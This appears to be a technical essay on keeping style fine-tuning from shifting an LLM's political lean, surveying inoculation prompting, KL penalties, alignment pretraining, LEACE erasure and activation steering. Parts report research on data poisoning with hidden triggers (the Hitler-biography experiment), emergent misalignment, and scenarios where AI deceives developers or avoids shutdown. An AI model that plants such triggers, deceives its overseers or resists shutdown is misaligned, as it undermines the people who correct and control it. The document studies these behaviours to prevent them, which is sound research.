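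Another of their experiments tested a link much like the one between style and stance. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or lower. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. In the best case, training prompts that stated the false rule recovered most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse. A political version of the prompt might read, "Formal answers take the left-leaning side more often than informal ones."

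Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the candidate instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior before training. Across four settings, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The developer could ask the original model political questions under each candidate instruction and pick the one that moves its answers furthest left. The method requires knowing about the unwanted trait in advance, and in preliminary experiments it seemed to weaken with longer training.

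Neither group tested political views. Wichers and colleagues came closest when they trained a model on hostile but persuasive replies from a Reddit debating forum. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the model's later replies less hostile and slightly more persuasive, but the researchers did not measure which positions the model took.

Inoculation can also suppress a trait that the developer wants. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the model is trained to predict the prompt as well as the answer. A developer who wants to keep a house style should therefore train the model to predict only the answers.

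A more serious problem is that the trait can return under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They trained ten more copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction in the prompt, but nearly always did so with that one. They also did so at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

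A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the model gave the Hitler answers again only when prompted with very similar instructions. In another experiment, training a model on its own outputs helped. With the original instruction in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on another model's.

The Hitler dataset involves a political figure, but the tests measured what the model called itself and how harmful it was, not its positions on issues. If political inoculation fails the same way, the model could lean left whenever a user mentions being progressive. It might even do so when a company instructs it never to take the left-leaning side, because that instruction resembles the one from training.

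Some triggers have little to do with the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on flawed code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave harmful answers under instructions as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant". It did so especially often under an instruction that closely resembled the ones xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. The original GPT-4.1 and a copy trained on secure code didn't show this pattern.

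### Penalizing changes on other subjects

A developer can also directly penalize changes in the model's behavior on other subjects. Along with the fine-tuning examples, the training algorithm uses prompts on unrelated subjects and applies a KL penalty to any change in the model's probabilities on those prompts. The penalty applies only outside the training domain.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for harmful behavior, not politics, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, a broad change of persona is the easier solution for a model to learn.

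A simplified case shows how a broad change can be easier for training to make than a narrow one. Suppose training can adjust two numbers in a network. Raising the first by one unit moves the model's answers one point to the right on every subject. Raising the second by one unit moves them half a point to the right, but only on economics. If the training examples are right-leaning economics answers, the usual algorithm adjusts each number in proportion to its effect on those answers, so it raises the first twice as much as the second. For every 1.25 points of movement on economics, one point comes from the first number and 0.25 from the second. The model therefore moves 80% as far on every other subject as it does on economics, although no example mentions those subjects.

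A strong penalty on changes in other subjects keeps the first number fixed. Training then has to raise the second number by two units to move the model one point on economics, which is a larger change to the network than the broad solution needs. The developer has to keep the penalty in place throughout training, because the first number is still the more effective one. If the developer lifts the penalty and continues training on the same examples, 80% of any further movement will again be general.

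A developer who fine-tunes a model for a house style wants the style of its political answers to change, but a penalty on all changes in probability would also discourage this. It would be better to penalize only changes in the share of answers that take each side. That penalty could stop fine-tuning from adding a link between style and ideology, but it would not remove one learned in pretraining, because it would preserve the original model's share of left-leaning answers in each style.

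### Adding documents during pretraining

Models learn the link during pretraining, so a developer might try to weaken it there. The best-known experiment on changing a model's dispositions this way is *Alignment Pretraining*, which tests whether models behave badly partly because so much of their training text describes AI systems that do.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added documents written by language models, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act either well or badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

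They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which involved something like deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
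| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added text about well-behaved AI still made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text.

The documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of the base model's training (about 500 million tokens of documents). After fine-tuning, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

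These models were small, the questions had only two possible answers, and fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning. The documents also did not stop models from becoming broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. This matters for house styles because the problem there also comes from fine-tuning examples that have a wider meaning than the developer intended.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, and then trained them to reason, partly by reinforcement learning. On the original scenarios, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than the smaller models had. In more realistic conversations, both copies behaved at least as well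 as a copy trained on neither kind of document, with no consistent difference between the two. All three had similar average scores when they carried out tasks as agents.

One explanation OpenAI offers is that text about either good or bad AI behavior makes both more salient. The test used far less text than the full pretraining experiment and added it only after pretraining, so it doesn't rule out a lasting effect from using more text or adding it earlier.

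*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) comes closer to a political test. The researchers gave several models midtraining documents that associated cream cheese with either affordability or America. They then fine-tuned the models with or without examples of liking cream cheese, to see whether those examples would bring out the associated value. The experiment resembles the problem of house style because it tests which values come with examples of a trivial preference.

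The results varied greatly between models. Mistral's Nemo showed the strongest effect for affordability and none for America, while Llama showed the reverse. In three models, the documents about America produced more pro-American sentiment without the cream cheese examples than with them. A developer therefore couldn't rely on midtraining to determine which values later examples would bring out.

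For style and ideology, the added documents could describe AI assistants that give the same political answer in formal and casual prose, which would leave the model's knowledge of human writers unchanged. Or they could be political writing, with extra formal right-leaning and informal left-leaning text to weaken the association the model learns. That would make the model somewhat worse at guessing what real authors think, an ability that translators and novelists need it to have.

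Variengien (2026) argues in *Alignment pretraining could backfire* that a capable model could recognize that documents written for this purpose are fabricated, partly because nothing else in its training text refers to them. The model might then adopt the role of a child who discovers that its parents raised it on a false picture of the world, and come to distrust its developers.

A commenter replied that there is no evidence for this and that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic. They also cited an experiment in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether a model absorbed its claims. Variengien answered that implanted beliefs in the same experiment were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that pretraining would use hundreds of times as much synthetic text. He agreed that the evidence for his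 argument is weak.

Another commenter asked what would happen if developers gave more weight to real documents instead, but suspected there might not be enough real writing about well-behaved AI. Political writing is easier to find, since conservative law professors and left-wing forum users produce plenty of it.

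## Removing a link inside the model and checking that it is gone

A developer can also try to remove a link by editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If an author's party can be inferred from these numbers, the developer can try to remove that information, either during fine-tuning or while people are using the model.

### Reading party from activations

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. After each layer, it has 4,096 numbers for every token. A linear probe is a small separate model that guesses some property, such as party, by giving each of these numbers a weight and adding up the results:

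score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆,

where the *h*'s are the activations and the *w*'s are the weights. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text's score measures how far along that direction it lies.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes of this kind on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers and above 0.92 from layer 14 on. At layer 18 it was 0.935 on held-out tweets. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the activations contain more information about party than the model's answers reveal.

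Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. In Tam's data, this method worked much worse, with an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18.

A model may represent ideology along more than one direction. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, learned directions that predict legislators' positions on a standard ideological scale. Steering a model along them worked well for detecting political bias but less well for simulating votes. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate directions for separate political dimensions. A developer who deletes one direction may therefore leave others in place.

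### Linear erasure step by step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed a way to erase a property with a mathematical guarantee. After the edit, no linear probe can predict the property better than by ignoring the activations and making the same guess for every text. They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average activations. Equal averages are enough because, under the usual penalties for wrong guesses, a linear probe can do no better than it would if every text had its group's average activations. If the groups share an average, the probe would then get the same input for every text and could only make the same guess each time.

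As an invented example, suppose a model has only two activations and reads two left-leaning and two right-leaning texts:

| Text | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Left-leaning B | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Right-leaning C | (4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Right-leaning D | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) |

Before erasure, the left-leaning texts average (−1, 0) and the right-leaning ones (1, 0). A linear probe can separate them perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives −1 for both left-leaning texts and 1 for both right-leaning ones.

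LEACE works in three steps:

1. Whiten the data, which means switching to new coordinates that are uncorrelated and equally spread out. Here, the first number minus the second can serve as one coordinate, and the second number divided by √5 as the other.
2. Remove the part that correlates with party. The two parties' averages now differ only in the first new coordinate, so LEACE sets it to its overall average, 0, for every text.
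3. Convert back to the original coordinates. The difference between the two original numbers is now 0, so both equal the old second number.

Both parties now average (0, 0), and each text has moved by exactly 1. Setting the first original number to 0 would also have made the averages equal, but the average squared change would have been 6 instead of 1. LEACE makes the smallest change that provides the guarantee. Its general formula is

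r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation, W whitens the data, P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

### What another reader can still find

After erasure, the four texts in the example lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the right-leaning ones at the ends. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives each text a 50% chance of being right-leaning. But a probe that squares each position gets 1 for both left-leaning texts and 9 for both right-leaning ones, so it classifies all four correctly. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, and they could recover party in a similar way.

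Before LEACE, researchers had already found that information can remain in a model's representations after it seems to have been removed. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a network to hide writers' demographic traits from an adversary, a second network trained to predict them. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterward on the same representations could still detect the traits. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Goldberg found that stereotypically male words still clustered together in word vectors "debiased" for gender, as did stereotypically female words.

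He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe's failure to find a link can be meaningless. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained linear probe does no better than chance by construction, so the developer has to test on new data.

They also prove that when two properties are associated, erasing one across all the data must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased property readable within subgroups. This matters for anyone who wants to keep a style and drop the views that go with it.

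The running example shows why. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of formal and informal answers, and 70% of the formal answers and 45% of the informal ones lean left. Then 61% of its left-leaning answers are formal, compared with 35% of its right-leaning ones. Suppose also that a linear score averages 1 for formal answers and 0 for informal ones, regardless of stance. The score then averages 0.61 for left-leaning answers and 0.35 for right-leaning ones, so it also predicts stance. An eraser that equalizes those two averages must either remove the score's information about style or make the score's average differ between left-leaning and right-leaning answers of the same style.

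He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, not text. After LEACE, the erased property usually remained detectable among images that shared the other property. Their own variant erases differences within each subgroup. Applied to a link between formality and stance, it would keep formality detectable but leave stance predictable from formality, so the link would remain.

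A developer could avoid the conflict by fitting the eraser on counterbalanced text, in which half of the answers in each style lean left. But the model's later layers would still have learned in pretraining that formal writers tend to lean left, so they could infer party again from the remaining formality. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to counter this, though the guarantee still covers only linear classifiers.

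### Editing activations during hiring decisions

Editing activations has worked against discrimination in résumé screening where instructions failed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the experiment that prompted the online discussion of the educated-writer conjecture. They gave models the same résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and told the models not to discriminate.

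The instructions worked in a simple version of the task. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The researchers also checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

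Karvonen and Marks then learned directions for race and gender from a separate set of simple, artificial decisions. They had four open-weight models read résumés and, at every token and in every layer, moved the activations along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's or Emory's, even though the researchers had learned the directions from more explicit clues. This is encouraging for style, which is also an indirect clue to who is writing. But when other researchers had earlier tried to erase race from two smaller models, they cut bias by only about half, and the edit carried over poorly to new prompt formats.

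Setting the race and gender components to the midpoint lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Setting them to zero instead left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

A link is also easier to remove from hiring decisions than from political prose. Race should have no effect on whether a candidate gets an interview, so the developer can remove its influence throughout the task. But a model that helps people write about politics must retain information about what Republicans and Democrats tend to say.

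### Acting during fine-tuning

An edit applied only while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the edit gets the old behavior back. Other methods try to prevent the model from learning a trait during fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one by prompting a model to show the trait, prompting it to behave well, and subtracting the average activations of the good answers from those of the bad ones. Subtracting the vector while the model is in use suppresses the trait.

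In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector while fine-tuning the model on examples that might teach the trait, and removes it afterward. As with inoculation prompting, the weights then need to change less to fit the examples, because the vector already supplies the trait.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful answers from narrow fields, which normally makes a model harmful more broadly. Preventative steering cut this broader harm by about 97% on average. But it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a model's accuracy on math problems from 66% to 91%, but accuracy fell to 38% when a strong "evil" vector was added.

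Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught a model 1,000 new facts, which also made it invent more false claims. Steering against invention during use brought the false claims back down but cut the model's accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%. Preventative steering reduced false claims equally well and left accuracy at 79%.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues got weaker results, perhaps because they steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Depending on the model and trait, even their strongest setting left trait scores between 28% and 95%. The steering also changed behavior they had not targeted. Steering against invented claims cut one Qwen model's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while steering against flattery raised Llama's from 8%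 to 12%. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects.

To keep fine-tuning on a house style from also shifting a model's politics, a developer could build a vector from left-leaning and right-leaning answers and add it during fine-tuning. The two sets of answers would need to match in style. If the left-leaning ones were more formal, the vector would also add formality, and the model might not learn the intended style.

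Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen directions from the activations during training, so the model can't use them to fit the examples, and restores them afterward. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method cut the broad harm caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the method requires people to interpret features separately for each model, and that nobody has shown whether it works across a wider range of models and sizes.

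Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering away from a direction during training can backfire. They trained a Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a direction associated with harmful behavior. The share of harmful answers to unrelated questions rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. They suggest that removing a direction helps only when it is a shortcut that training doesn't need. Another possible explanation is preventative steering in reverse. Training may have pushed the model further toward the harmful direction to offset the steering, and the extra push may have remained when the steering stopped.

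None of these experiments tested political views. Even if the methods worked as well for politics, they would mainly stop fine-tuning from adding a political lean. Concept ablation fine-tuning restores the deleted directions when fine-tuning ends, so a link learned in pretraining could return with them.

### A partisan direction before and after fine-tuning

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what ordinary fine-tuning does to partisan information already in a model. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version, which Meta made through repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection of high-scoring answers, and DPO.

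Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others were about history, science or everyday subjects such as cooking steak. Tam then measured each sentence's position at layer 18 along the partisan direction learned from the tweets, where positive scores are Republican and negative ones Democratic.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model |
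|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.50 and 1.25 | −0.01 and 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and said that Medicare for All would "be a disaster". The chat model described abortion access as a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against.

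Tam learned the direction from the chat model's activations, so a low score in the base model may not mean that its activations are Democratic in the same sense. The narrowing of the range also depends heavily on the score of 1.25, which came from one sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The features in the last row of the table come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five with recognizable political content, including attacks on the Biden administration and advocacy on abortion and guns.

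In the chat model, all five features were inactive on all 84 prompts, but this is a smaller change than it may seem because they were only occasionally active in the base model. There, the feature for attacks on Biden was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and the one for abortion and guns was active on six prompts, including ones about breakfast and buying a car.

Tam next pushed the activations along individual features while the models wrote. When Tam pushed along the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the chat model still described them in neutral, official language. Tam concludes that fine-tuning left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the text.

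That conclusion is too strong for the chat model as a whole. In the earlier study, Tam pushed the same chat model along the whole partisan direction and changed its stances. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a "more equitable and effective" system when pushed left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also made up quotations from real politicians. Pushes along single features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5 points, while an equally large push along the whole direction moved it by 12. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the effect of individual features without removing the effect of the direction they contribute to.

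Deleting the direction didn't make the chat model reliably neutral either. Its description of Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but it also produced partisan claims, such as that Medicare for All is "a step back for patient care" and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the political lean may be spread throughout the weights, that more than one direction may represent partisanship, or that later layers may rebuild what the edit removed.

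### Formal layout that counts as Republican

The chat model's prompts scored 0.169 on average, on the Republican side of the scale, although Tam found its answers balanced. Most of this score, 0.114, is a constant that reflects where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. The features add 0.041, and the remaining 0.013 is error.

One feature, number 32143, accounts for about four-fifths of the features' net contribution. It contributed more than any other feature on every prompt except the one about steak. The tweets that activate it most cover subjects as different as civil rights, fentanyl and Chinese military spending, but they share a style, with numbered items, lettered subpoints, citations of sources and statistics, and the formal tone of an official investigation.

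Of the top 20 tweets, 18 were by Republicans. The probe had only tweets and party labels to learn from, so it formed its own link between style and ideology and treated orderly, formal lists as slightly Republican. Meta trained the chat model to write this way, which raises the model's partisan score.

The feature adds about 0.03 to each prompt's score, nearly a fifth of the distance between the average Democratic tweet (−0.086) and the average Republican tweet (0.080). A developer who used this probe before and after training a model to write in an orderly house style could see a shift to the right even if no stance had changed. Pushing the model left to correct that shift would give it a real left lean.

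The link is also the opposite of the one in the educated-writer conjecture, which associates polished writing with the left. Formal tweets by members of Congress and formal writing on the internet come from different people, so the same style can be associated with different parties in the two collections, and a probe trained on one may misclassify text from the other.

The developer could reduce the problem by training the probe on equal numbers of formal and informal texts from each party. They could also check the probe by rewriting some texts in another layout without changing their claims. If the scores changed, the probe would be measuring layout as well as politics.

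### Whether balanced output is enough

One reading of Tam's results is that the chat model behaves as a developer should want. Users see only its answers, which were balanced, and the model retains useful information about how partisans write. On this reading, a party direction that can be read from its activations is no more a defect than a human editor's ability to recognize partisan prose.

Tam prefers the other reading, that the neutrality is superficial and may break down. A model picks up information about its user over a conversation, and Tam argues that enough partisan clues could bias its answers toward one side. The study did not test this. Steering the activations directly can change the model's stances if the steering is strong enough, but this doesn't show that an ordinary conversation affects the activations as strongly.

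Other research supports the idea that such directions last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable directions for four traits, including malice and rudeness, within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Those early directions could still steer the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. None of the four traits was political, though rudeness is largely a matter of style.

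Tam also uses the balanced answers to explain why other researchers find that chat models lean left. Many of those researchers use questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree, so it can't present both sides. Tam thinks this format may make the model's choices lean left even though its ordinary answers don't.

The question format may explain some of the disagreement, but Tam did not give the same model both kinds of question. Rozado found a left lean in policy recommendations that chat models wrote freely, so the format can't be the whole explanation. A lean that appears only when a model is pressed for a direct answer can also matter, since users press for such answers and companies use models to make yes-or-no decisions.

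Generalizing from Tam's study to current models would be risky. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Meta trained it without reinforcement learning. The probe learned to predict political party from politicians' tweets, which is not the same as ideology among ordinary writers. Tam also didn't vary the style of the prompts, so the study can't show whether the chat model's stances still depend on style.

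### An acceptance test

The final test of whether a developer has removed a link has to examine the model's answers rather than rely on a probe. A linear probe can miss what another kind of probe finds, and a successful probe may only show that the model still contains information about how partisans write.

The developer can ask the model the same political questions in matched styles, both as open questions and as forced choices, and count refusals separately. They could require the whole 95% interval for the odds ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. That takes about 620 independent answers per style if half of the answers lean left and the measured ratio is exactly 1. Four tests follow, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

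If training compared formal with informal prose, the developer should also test the model on styles the training didn't include, such as legal memos, sports commentary, terse lists and regional dialects. A model that passes on the original pair but fails on these has learned to treat those two styles alike but still infers politics from other styles. The developer would then need to include more styles in the training examples or in the data used to find the direction.

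The developer should keep some issues out of training, such as zoning or school vouchers, and test the model on them. If the link is gone for rent control, which was in training, but remains for zoning, training has corrected the model's answers only on the issues it covered. After an edit to the activations, the same result would suggest that the deleted direction represents only part of the model's politics, as in Tam's results for Sanders and Medicare. If the link appears only when the model is forced to choose between positions, it is still there, and the balanced format of the model's other answers hides it.

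**Long conversations.** The developer can write two versions of a conversation about cooking and travel, with the same 20 user messages reworded in a different style, and end both with the same political question. If each message contains an independent cue that is 1.2 times as common among left-leaning writers, the 20 cues together are about 38 times as common among them. An odds ratio that is close to 1 after one message but grows with each further message would show that the model still infers politics from style and that training has only raised the amount of evidence it needs.

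**Harmless further training.** Finally, the developer should fine-tune a copy of the model on a few hundred examples with no political content, such as arithmetic problems, and then repeat the other three tests. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that old tendencies can return with further training. Kaczér and colleagues report that a KL penalty suppressed broadly harmful behavior, but a little training without the penalty brought it back.

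Almost any fine-tuning changes some political answers, so the original model needs the same extra training for comparison. Suppose the repaired model's odds ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.9, while the original's stays near 2.85. That would mean the repair suppressed the link without removing what produces it. A company that controls all later training could still use the model if it repeated the tests after every update, but one that lets customers fine-tune the model could not rely on the link staying suppressed.
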